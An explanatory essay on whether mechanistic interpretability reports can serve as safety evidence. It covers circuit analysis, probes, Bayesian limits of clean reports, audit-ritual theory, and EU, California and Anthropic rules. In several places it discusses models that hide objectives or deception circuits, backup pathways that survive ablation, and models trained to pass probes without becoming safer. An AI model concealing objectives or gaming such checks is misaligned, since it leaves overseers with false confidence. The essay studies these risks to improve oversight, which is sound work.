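# Mechanistic interpretability as safety evidence, and the risk that it becomes a compliance ritual

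## What interpretability reports are, and when checking becomes a ritual

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal computations to explain how they produce its behaviour. It is needed because engineers choose the data and write the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules by which the trained network turns a question into an answer. Training leaves those rules spread over billions of numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it.

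Developers and some governance researchers now want to use interpretability findings as evidence that a model is safe. Before releasing a model, a company would examine the model's internals and report that it found no sign of, for example, a hidden objective. The report would give a regulator, customer or insurer some confidence in the model. But such a report can be entirely accurate and still reassure people about a dangerous system.

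### A circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes one kind of sentence. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The team generated similar sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. This measure is generous. The model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, and a later study of the same task, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), recorded 79.7% accuracy.

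As a model processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. In GPT-2 small, much of this computation happens in 144 attention heads, which carry information from one word's position to another. To find out which heads matter for the Mary sentence, a researcher can use activation patching. The researcher runs the model on the sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, then copies one head's activations from the second run into the first. If Mary's lead over John shrinks, that head was carrying something the answer depends on. Wang and colleagues used a refinement called path patching, which changes a head's value only along chosen routes, to separate its direct effect on the output from effects that pass through other heads.

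Working backwards from the output, the team arrived at a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that, by their account, carries out the behaviour. It has 26 heads in seven groups. At the circuit's core, some heads, active at the second "John", detect that the name has already occurred. Others use that signal to turn attention away from "John", and the name mover heads then copy the remaining name. The team tested the copying claim separately by checking whether a head's output favours whatever name it attends to. The three name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%.

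The researchers then tested the circuit by switching off every head outside it, replacing those heads' activations with an average over sentences with unrelated names, and checking whether the remainder could still do the task. They call this faithfulness, though the word usually has a wider sense, the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produced the behaviour. A circuit can reproduce the right answers without being faithful in that sense. They also tested whether the circuit contains every part the model uses (completeness) and whether it contains idle parts (minimality). Wang and colleagues report that the circuit did better than a naive alternative but failed the hardest tests.

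Some of the gaps they admit matter a lot for safety work. The circuit consists only of attention heads, but the model cannot do the task without the other processing blocks between the attention layers. The backup name mover heads were a stranger finding. They do not normally move the name to the output, but they take over when the researchers knock out the regular name movers. So a test that disables one head can show little effect because another takes over, and the behaviour may survive when a researcher removes a mechanism. Barez and colleagues give a similar example of false confidence, in which a report concludes that the circuit for deceptive behaviour is gone when a backup pathway has emerged after the removal.

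A circuit-level report contains a behaviour and a way of scoring it, a diagram of components and their roles, the interventions that support those roles, and, in a good report, a list of what the diagram leaves out. Wang and colleagues could do this because they knew the behaviour beforehand and could generate as many examples of it as they liked. A safety report often has to support an absence claim, a claim that the model lacks some property. If that property is a hidden objective, there may be no examples to patch, and nobody can say in advance which components the objective would use.

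### Features, probes and attributions

Attention heads and single neurons are convenient units to study, but they tend to respond to several unrelated things at once. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats this as one of the field's basic obstacles. Many researchers therefore look for features, patterns of activation that each correspond to one recognisable concept. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break activations into many features, few of them active at once. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports that the company found over 30 million features this way in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. He suspects that even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts. Researchers can also join features into circuits. For example, when asked for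 the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model activates a "Dallas" feature, which triggers "Texas", which together with "capital" leads to "Austin".

These features belong to the second network, the sparse autoencoder. It can reconstruct the original model's activations closely while computing them differently, and Barez and colleagues warn against treating a low reconstruction error as proof that it has captured the model's computation. A sensible label for a feature, such as "deception", also does not show that the model uses the feature in what it does next.

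A probe is a simple classifier that learns to detect a property from a model's activations. To detect deception, for example, an analyst collects activations from honest and deceptive answers, trains the classifier to tell them apart, and applies it to new cases. Probes need little compute and can run while a model is in use, which makes them attractive for monitoring. But they only detect correlations. A model reading a story about a liar has to represent lying to follow the plot, and a probe may respond to that representation even though the model itself isn't lying.

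Attribution methods score how much each input or component contributed to an output. For the Mary sentence, such a method would score every word or every head. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish explaining why a model made a particular decision, the aim of much of this work, from explaining how the model solves a general class of problems, the aim of mechanistic research. In practice, analysts mix the two and use attribution scores to decide where to look for a mechanism. This saves effort, but they then don't examine whatever scores low.

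### Assurance, compliance and ritual

Assurance is evidence and argument that justify confidence in a stated safety claim, while compliance is conformity with a rule. Audits typically assess compliance. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually against predefined standards. If a standard requires the wrong evidence, a developer can comply without providing assurance. For example, if a rule required developers to file "a mechanistic analysis of the model", a company could fully comply by filing an accurate description of the circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John, which wouldn't show whether the model has a hidden objective.

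Better documentation standards help only so far. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for circuit claims, with a tool in which a language model reads the written explanation and looks for explicit evidence on each point. That should catch write-ups that skip an important validity check. But the tool examines only the write-up, so an explanation can pass even if the circuit is wrong. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) sets a more demanding standard, that a second analyst with the same system and the same tool should reach a compatible account, and argues that current circuit evidence falls short of it. Agreement is a fair minimum, but it isn't enough, since two analysts who approve every model they see will always agree.

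*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) helps explain why people keep up a check that tells them so little. Researchers kept finding that organisations maintained elaborate charts, programmes and procedures that daily work did not follow. Meyer and Rowan argue that much formal structure exists because the surrounding society expects it. An organisation that adopts the accepted procedures gains legitimacy and resources, whether or not the procedures improve the work. Meyer and Rowan include technical methods in this argument. Of techniques that have become expected in a trade, they write: "Their use displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence."

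Procedures that come from outside an organisation often fit its work badly, and close inspection would reveal this. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations therefore let the procedure and the work drift apart, which they call decoupling. The procedure officially stays in place, but managers avoid collecting data that would show how far the work departs from it. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," Meyer and Rowan write. Everyone assumes that everyone else is doing the job properly, and inspection becomes ceremonial. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government agencies also accept credentials at face value, because doing so is more stable and certain than inspecting the work.

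The theory applies best where outputs are hard to evaluate. Schools and research units, for example, have more room for ceremony than a manufacturer whose customers can easily judge its product. It is very hard to tell whether a model conceals an objective, so the theory gives a reason to expect decoupling in AI safety work. But it is a general argument about organisations, illustrated mostly with schools and hospitals, and is not evidence that decoupling has happened at any AI company. People can take part in a ritual sincerely and work hard at it, and Meyer and Rowan stressed that ceremonial confidence is not fraudulent. They also left open whether decoupled organisations do worse overall.

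Michael Power, of the London School of Economics, applied this line of thought to auditing. *The Audit Society* (1997) describes an explosion of checking in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, when medical, environmental, teaching and technology audits joined financial ones. Power ties this growth to political demands for accountability, and the book's subtitle, "Rituals of Verification", summarizes the thesis. An audit reliably produces comfort, but it is usually hard to know how well that comfort reflects the state of what was audited, since few outsiders can tell a good audit from a poor one by reading the final opinion. *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?* (2022) is Power's self-critical account of how the thesis came about. The thesis is an interpretation of a social trend and includes no estimate of how often audits miss things.

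### When a clean report counts as evidence

However, a clean report is evidence of safety only if an unsafe model is less likely than a safe one to receive it, so we need to know how often each does. If both are equally likely to receive it, the report provides no information about safety, however much skill and work went into it. We can therefore define a "compliance ritual", without reference to anyone's motives, as a checking procedure that people carry out and accept even though its result would be much the same for a safe and an unsafe system.

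An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Of 1,000 models, 100 are unsafe, so a given model has a 10% chance of being unsafe before any check. If the method raises a false alarm on 1% of safe models, 891 of the 900 safe models get a clean report.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are unsafe and the method wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. If it catches 95% of the unsafe models, 5 of the 896 clean reports are for unsafe models, so a model with a clean report has about a 0.6% chance of being unsafe. If it catches only half, 50 of the 941 clean reports are for unsafe models, and the chance is about 5%. If it flags unsafe models no more often than safe ones, 99 of the 990 clean reports are for unsafe models, and the chance stays at 10%. In general, with prior probability p, detection rate d and false alarm rate f, the probability that a model with a clean report is unsafe equals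 p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

| Share of unsafe models the method catches | Chance a model is unsafe after a clean report | Chance a model is unsafe after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 91% |
| 50% | 5% | 85% |
| 1% (same as the false alarm rate) | 10% | 10% |

The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one. A method that misses half of all unsafe models is a poor basis for declaring a model safe, but when it does raise an alarm, the alarm is correct about 85% of the time. Interpretability can therefore find real faults even though finding none means little. Much of the disagreement about its usefulness may come from people thinking of different columns.

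The false alarm rate, by contrast, hardly affects how far a clean report can be trusted. In the 95% case, raising it from 1% to 20% only increases the chance of an unsafe model after a clean report from 0.6% to 0.7%. A low false alarm rate is therefore little reason to trust a developer's clean results.

Real cases are harder than the table for two reasons. First, the 10% has to describe models that have already passed the ordinary behavioural tests, because those are the models a developer proposes to release. If an interpretability method catches the same unsafe models as the behavioural tests, its detection rate among the remaining ones could be close to zero, even if it was high on the full set. Second, the detection rate depends on the whole procedure, including the choice of what to publish. If a method catches half of unsafe models, and the developer runs three independent versions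 of it and files whichever comes out clean, an unsafe model gets a clean filing 87.5% of the time, and the filing lowers the 10% only to about 9%.

### What the main parties hold

Amodei makes the most hopeful case, which is in effect a forecast about the detection rate. The essay's long-run aim is a "brain scan" for AI with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Amodei argues that behavioural tests cannot do this alone because the tester is looking for deceit, and testing for it this way is a little like asking people whether they are terrorists. Anthropic's stated goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and Amodei would "bet strongly" on a dependable diagnostic tool within five to ten years. In keeping with a forecast, Amodei opposed any legal mandate for such scans at that stage, because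 it was unclear what a law should require, and preferred that companies disclose how they use interpretability before release.

In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue that audits, certification, insurance and procurement all need verifiable causal evidence about what happens inside a model, and that mechanistic interpretability can supply it where behavioural training and testing cannot. They want developers to design models for inspection from the start, with logs that let an outside auditor trace an output to a circuit, and they imagine insurers pricing risk by the robustness of safety-critical circuits. They also warn that "explanation theater", compelling narratives that fail under scrutiny, could give auditors false confidence. They concede that the tools do not yet scale to the largest models and propose pilot audits on medium-sized open ones.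 The paper is a proposal and does not measure how often such an audit would catch an unsafe model.

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that the hope for mechanistic interpretability rests on a misunderstanding of neural networks. They are complex systems, like the weather, and meteorologists do not forecast by tracking molecules. An explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind has to compress terabytes of weights into something like a paragraph, which leaves out the edge cases where the danger often lies. The paper also describes a track record of early excitement followed by disappointment. For example, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when researchers tried a different dataset. Sparse autoencoders also did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful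 intent in users' messages.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's alternative, representation engineering, also studies a model's internals, but it starts from patterns of activity across many neurons instead of trying to rebuild the mechanism piece by piece. Their objection therefore applies most strongly to circuit-level explanations and much less to probes. It is also compatible with using a method that explains very little but still gives useful warnings.

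Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie raised the worry about false reassurance earlier, in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), arguing that interpretability can be harmful because it gives people a false sense of control and makes them feel they have guarantees when they have very few. The post also complained of "safety washing", research that makes the big laboratories' work on more capable systems look legitimate. It questioned listing a model's features and checking each for danger, because a feature that responds to guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at recognising guns.

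Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied under the post that this was the wrong way to reason about new science, because its uses are hard to imagine before the breakthroughs come. He also argued that interpretability was the best available way to understand how deep learning works. In a later review of the post, Charbel-Raphaël conceded that sparse autoencoders had worked better than expected, that simple probes had caught models with planted backdoors, and that calling the auditing of deception "out of reach" had been slightly too strong. He kept the warning about a false sense of control, with a stated confidence of 70 to 90%.

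By November 2026, the field's own survey included that warning. Barez and colleagues, who include several prominent interpretability researchers, write that false confidence may be the most insidious risk of the work they describe. In their hypothetical case, a team announces that it found no deception circuit after an analysis that covered 30% of the model's computations. To apply the test above, assume generously that the circuit is equally likely to be anywhere in the model and that the team would recognise it on sight. The detection rate is then 30%, and a clean report lowers a 10% risk to about 7%. The survey recommends that teams report finding no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than claim that none exists. Barez and colleagues also want behavioural and adversarial tests alongside any mechanistic analysis, which they do not accept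 as sufficient evidence by itself. With the recommended wording, readers can see how much of the model the team searched, but they still need to know how often the same search would find such a circuit in a model that has one.

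## What laws and company policies ask for

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires developers to examine a model's internals or to measure how often such an examination would find a fault. But the AI Act has some wording that a circuit report could satisfy, and one developer, Anthropic, has included mechanistic interpretability in its safety policy. How much these provisions matter depends on their exact wording, their dates, and who checks the result.

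### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heaviest documentation duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that can make a system high-risk, such as screening job applicants or scoring credit. Other systems fall under Annex I because they are part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device. The company that develops a system is its provider, and an organisation that uses it, such as a bank, is a deployer.

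Providers must draw up technical documentation, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what goes in it. Point 2(b) covers "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", along with the main design choices and what the system optimises for. A circuit diagram would fit under "general logic", but so would a page explaining that a neural network ranks applicants by predicted job performance. Most of point 2(b) concerns the designers' choices, which they can describe without knowing what the network learned. Point 2(e) requires an assessment of human oversight, including the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs. An attribution method that highlights which parts of a job application raised its score would meet this requirement more directly than a circuit would.

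The duties behind point 2(e) are in Articles 13 and 14. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Article 14(4)(c) requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system "to correctly interpret" its output, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". This is the current text, as given in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example, so a provider might comply with good instructions and training alone.

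Some practitioners already connect these articles to explanation methods. An engineering guide, aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, matches explainability techniques to specific paragraphs of Article 13. *Explanation Multiplicity* converts circuit findings into Annex IV statements to test whether such statements are stable enough to file. One example is the statement that a behaviour depends mainly on a model's early layers.

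Article 86 instead covers explanations for people affected by a decision. If a deployer relies on an Annex III system for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, the affected person can, with some exceptions, demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank could tell a rejected loan applicant that missed payments lowered the credit score and that the loan officer gave the score a lot of weight, which would be far more useful to the applicant than a list of attention heads.

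Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, citing among other things delays in preparing the technical standards that providers would follow. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. Article 86 has a different start date, which appears to be 2 August 2026, the Act's general date according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, an unofficial copy of the consolidated text. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk start only in December 2027, so probably no one can use the right in Article 86 before then.

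| Provision | Relevant duty | Main reader | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex IV, point 2(b) | Describe the system's general logic and design | Authorities | 2 December 2027 (Annex III systems) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I systems) |
| Annex IV, point 2(e) | Assess oversight and the aids to interpreting outputs | Authorities | Same |
| Article 13 | Make outputs interpretable for deployers | Deployers | Same |
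| Article 14(4)(c) | Enable overseers to interpret outputs correctly | Overseers | Same |
| Article 55 | Evaluate general-purpose models with systemic risk | European Commission | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 86 | Explain individual decisions | Affected people | 2 August 2026, but probably without effect until December 2027 |

None of these provisions sets a standard for how faithful an explanation must be. The word "correctly" in Article 14(4)(c) comes closest, since someone who relies on a false explanation is not interpreting the output correctly, but the Act gives no way to measure faithfulness. By contrast, Article 15 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics they used.

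Authorities might be able to use point 2(g) of Annex IV to ask how a provider tested its explanations. It requires providers to report the metrics they used to measure compliance with the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 13 and 14. The provider would still choose the test and the pass mark, at least until technical standards set them.

A provider keeps this documentation for ten years and hands it over when an authority makes a reasoned request, as the text from Osborne Clarke shows, so "filing" is a slightly misleading word. Authorities might therefore never see a poor account of a system's logic. However, Article 82 lets them act against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk, so the drafters evidently did not equate compliance with safety. Somebody still has to notice the risk before authorities can act.

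### Rules for the most capable models

People who want to search models for hidden objectives worry mostly about the large general-purpose models that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google develop. For those that pose "systemic risk", Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. It does not require them to study the model's internals. An interpretability report could form part of the evaluation, but so could a report based entirely on the model's answers.

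The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, finished in July 2025, gives providers a more detailed, voluntary way to show that they comply. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, classify the evidence the code accepts as behavioural, meaning that it comes from a model's outputs. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, however, the Commission can request additional information and evaluate a model itself, through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording seems broad enough to include activations. Providers also risk a fine for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but it is unclear whether that would cover an honest circuit report that turns out to be wrong.

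SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on their assessments of catastrophic risk, and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Interpretability findings could support the risk assessment, but the act does not require them or set a standard for their quality. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

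SB 53 does include civil penalties, although Seth and Sankarapu write that it also dropped those. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own published framework. So California could enforce a specific interpretability test that a company wrote into its framework, but almost any effort would satisfy a statement that the company "considers interpretability evidence".

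### Anthropic's clause

The most explicit demand for interpretability comes from a company policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks that reached version 3.4 in July 2026. A table in the policy lists Anthropic's plans and its recommendations for the whole industry at each capability threshold. At the threshold for automated research and development, Anthropic plans systematic assessments of its Claude models' behavior, "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability and adversarial red-teaming to test our auditing methods".

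Anthropic will consider this very high threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons that probably include the automation of AI research. The second condition means roughly a doubling of the overall rate of progress. Version 3.4 clarifies that a constant or slowing rate would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic decides whether its models have crossed the threshold, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, Anthropic (2026) had already written in its log of policy changes that ruling out an earlier, lower research threshold required more subjective judgement than it would like.

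Somewhat oddly, the clause appears only here. Another row of the table covers misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, such as a model that could sabotage the training of its successors. A hidden objective would be especially dangerous there, but Anthropic's plan for that row is to describe its models' capabilities, tendencies and monitoring in its risk reports, and it doesn't mention interpretability. The company is free to use interpretability earlier, and already does so in its published assessments.

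The clause is also less binding than its "we will" suggests. A footnote describes the column as an overview of commitments made elsewhere, including in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's commentary on an earlier version for the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so California presumably can't enforce the clause unless it appears there too.

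An outside firm will check each year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but this review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". This review is close to a compliance ritual by design, because the firm could confirm that an assessment took place and included interpretability without asking whether the assessment would have caught anything.

Other parts of the policy are more demanding. At the same threshold, Anthropic plans to have a disinterested outside expert review its risk reports, and the reviewer may publish disagreements with their reasoning. The reviewer could object that the interpretability work was superficial. However, Anthropic's firmest commitment to this review covers only reports whose redactions would stop an outsider from judging the conclusions. Soft goals can have some effect too. Williams and Freund think the Roadmap adds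 real transparency, and Anthropic recorded meeting two of the goals in April 2026.

The word "meaningfully" leaves most of the important decisions to the company. Anthropic could satisfy it by using a few sparse autoencoder features to help explain some suspicious transcripts, or by giving an interpretability team broad access and the power to delay a release. The policy does not specify which methods to use, how much of the model to examine, or what to do if the team finds something alarming.

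The second half of the clause may be more valuable. If a red team plants faults in models and the auditors look for them, the company learns something about its detection rate. Anthropic plans to publish noteworthy findings from this work, but it does not specifically promise to publish that rate.

It is less clear whether OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made similar plans. Seth and Sankarapu's table groups OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework with Anthropic's policy in one row, which lists the evidence as behavioural and internal to the company and includes no interpretability requirement. But the table cites a 2024 version of Anthropic's policy and 2025 versions of the other two, so it would miss any clause added later, as it misses Anthropic's current one. This makes it weak evidence that the other two companies have no equivalent.

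### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu ask more broadly whether an outsider could check the safety claims that these texts call for. They also co-wrote *Interpretability as Alignment* and work at Lexsi Labs, a company in this field, so they would plausibly benefit if regulators began to ask for mechanistic evidence.

Their inventory has 21 rows. By their count, 17 are laws, standards and guidelines adopted since 2019 in 13 jurisdictions. The other four, included for comparison, are the OECD's 2019 AI recommendation, a UN resolution, the vetoed SB 1047 and the companies' voluntary frameworks. For each row, they estimate the access to a model that the accepted evidence presumes and compare it with the access independent evaluators routinely get. They call the difference the audit gap.

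The levels of access come from Casper and colleagues, who argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than a model's answers. In the inventory, behavioural access means sending the model questions and reading its outputs. "Outside-the-box" access adds documents, such as a summary of the training data. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as activations, usually under a confidentiality agreement. White-box access usually means permission to examine weights and activations as well as outputs, but the inventory also includes the training data and process. The inventory has a fifth level for state inspectors with special legal powers, which it uses for China.

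Seth and Sankarapu mark a row green if evaluators already have enough access, amber if a carefully controlled arrangement could close the gap, and red if evaluators would need access they do not have at any scale. The rows for SB 53, SB 1047 and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are red, and sixteen others are amber. The UN resolution has no colour. Singapore's AI Verify testing scheme is partly green because it focuses on properties that ordinary tests can measure, such as bias.

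The colours do not consistently follow the definitions. Many amber rows presume only behavioural access, which evaluators already have, so by the stated rule they should be green. SB 53 and Article 55 have the same access code, but one is red and the other amber. The colours seem to track whether behavioural evidence and documents could support the strongest claims that Seth and Sankarapu read into each text. For SB 53, those claims include the absence of hidden objectives, but the act requires developers to assess and disclose catastrophic risks, not to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the coding is partly normative and that they checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal text. SB 53 was one of the four, which makes the mistake about penalties more worrying.

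I would therefore treat the inventory as an argument about how to read these texts, not as a measurement of the gap.

A developer can still satisfy a law with its own statements and documents even if nobody outside the company can check the underlying claim. A model that hides an objective throughout testing leaves the same behavioural record as a model that never had one.

### The proposed evidence and its weak point

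To narrow the gap, Seth and Sankarapu want to extend the voluntary access that outside evaluators already have to include three kinds of mechanistic evidence. Their pilot starts with a specific claim, for example that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. The developer supplies a probe that predicts from the model's activations whether a prompt calls for the refusal. The developer also supplies activation-patching results that identify components whose removal sharply reduces refusals. Finally, the developer compares the model before and after safety training to show that the relevant direction or circuit emerged during that training.

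The evaluator reruns the developer's code in a secure computing environment that keeps the weights sealed, and publishes the outcome even if it cannot reproduce the results. An independent body or the evaluator sets minimum scores in advance. Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and smaller patching experiments feasible today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but regard full patching on models above 405 billion as aspirational.

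The probe needs an AUROC of at least 0.95. At that minimum, it gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case 95% of the time. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the centres of the curves are about 2.33 standard deviations apart. A threshold that allows a 1% false alarm rate then falls at about the centre of the positive curve, so the probe catches only about half of the positive cases. An evaluator who examines many responses from one model has more chances to catch that model, unless the probe misses the same kind of response every time.

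The example claim also poses an easier problem than the one that motivates the proposal. Behavioural tests can already show a lot about whether a model refuses dangerous requests. The pilot covers only claims that an evaluator can settle with a set of test cases, and "this model has no hidden objective" is hard to put in that form.

Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection to their scheme is that it could replace one fragile form of assurance with another. A probe result may reproduce perfectly, and a circuit may respond to patching as predicted, even though neither identifies what keeps the model safe. The report would then have "a veneer of causal explanation". They reply that no single line of evidence would be decisive, and that agreement among the three lines gives more support than any one. If the pilot fails to make such evidence reproducible, they want governments to narrow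 the claims that developers are asked to support, rather than standardise a weak substitute.

The second part of this reply is better than the first. Agreement among three tests helps only as far as they fail for different reasons. Here the developer writes the code for all three, and the before-and-after comparison may track the same direction that the probe found. If that direction is irrelevant to safety, both results are misleading. Seth and Sankarapu themselves warn that a developer could train a model to produce a clean probe result or a neat circuit without making it safer. They say they would substantially revise their view if pilots showed that the three classes distinguish safe models from sophisticated misaligned ones no better than good behavioural tests do. A pilot that made this comparison would be more informative than another successful reproduction.

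### How much of the ritual exists today

The idea that laws will turn interpretability into a compliance ritual is still a prediction. The provisions that come closest to requiring interpretability do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and even then a provider could probably comply without any mechanistic evidence. Article 55 and SB 53 already apply, but neither makes interpretability a condition of release. Even Seth and Sankarapu propose only a voluntary pilot.

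Several of the conditions for a compliance ritual already exist. The AI Act uses terms such as "general logic" and "correctly interpret" but sets no test of whether an explanation is faithful, and Anthropic's plan depends on a word the company can interpret for itself. If the technical standards for high-risk systems accept an explanation because it follows a recognised method, providers will have a reason to produce such explanations whether or not they are faithful. If the standards instead require providers to show how often the method detects known faults, they will make it much harder to pass off a weak method as assurance.

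## What theory says an explanation can prove

The AI Act's phrase "correctly interpret" implies that an output has a correct interpretation, and a demand for a faithful circuit implies that a model has a correct explanation. When researchers checked this on networks small enough to search completely, they usually found many conflicting explanations that passed the field's tests equally well.

### Several explanations for one network

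In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions leave only one possible value for it. If we know only that two numbers add up to ten, for example, neither number is identifiable. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to mechanistic interpretability. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards. An explanation here is an algorithm plus its location in the network, so two explanations conflict if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons.

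The team trained a small network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, so a computer can list every possible circuit in it. The team ran each circuit without the rest of the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read every neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent readings, for a total of about 45,500.

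Working in the opposite direction gave a similar result. The researchers took two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. To count as a match, the network and the algorithm had to give the same output after the researchers changed a step in the algorithm and made the corresponding change in the network. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

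These explanations do differ. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1, but not both. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. The answers always agree, but only the first method has a step that detects two 1s. A single neuron can also support different readings. In an invented example, a neuron outputs 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. An analyst who counts any output above 0.3 as a 1 will call it an OR gate, and one who sets the threshold at 0.7 will call it an AND gate. Both labels fit every input, and the standards include no rule for choosing the threshold.

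As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the team started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

The counts probably overstate how much analysts would disagree, since two circuits that differ by one connection count separately. Training a network on up to four tasks at once also reduced the number of explanations, and language models learn far more tasks than that. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over to large models, but they think someone would then have to show why it disappears.

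There is some evidence that a model's behaviour can have more than one accurate causal explanation. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three small language models questions that require two facts, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. Yavuz then copied in the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question, whose answer is Simba, and the models' preference shifted from Scar to Simba. Because 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test them all. Across the three models, the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change it. A report that named only one of these subsets as the cause would be accurate but incomplete. Such alternatives were rarer when the model was confident (4 of 13 cases) than when it was not (13 of 15), although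 Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the results.

Another of Yavuz's experiments is more worrying for readers of circuit reports. On questions about capital cities, switching off 12 chosen neurons cut a model's lead for the right answer by 27%, while switching off random neurons did almost nothing. Such a result is the usual evidence that a group of neurons matters. But when Yavuz replaced the chosen neurons' values with their values from questions about other capitals, the answer barely changed. The neurons seem to supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs for all such questions, and Yavuz found no sign that they carry anything specific to Paris.

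*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves more generally that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if the rule for translating activations into the algorithm's variables can be non-linear. Analysts usually require a linear rule to keep the translation simple. Without that restriction, the rule can in effect perform the algorithm's computation itself. The paper even matches an algorithm for completing sentences about Mary and John to tiny models that cannot do the task. Anyone who reports such a match therefore has to state how complicated a translation they allowed.

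### When uniqueness matters

Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues use this example to ask whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not care whether it is. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) similarly counts helping people intervene on a model as a key virtue of mechanistic explanations. Suppose a developer finds one of several circuits behind an unwanted behaviour and alters it. If the behaviour stops on new test cases and the model otherwise works as before, the repair has succeeded, even if another team would have identified a different circuit.

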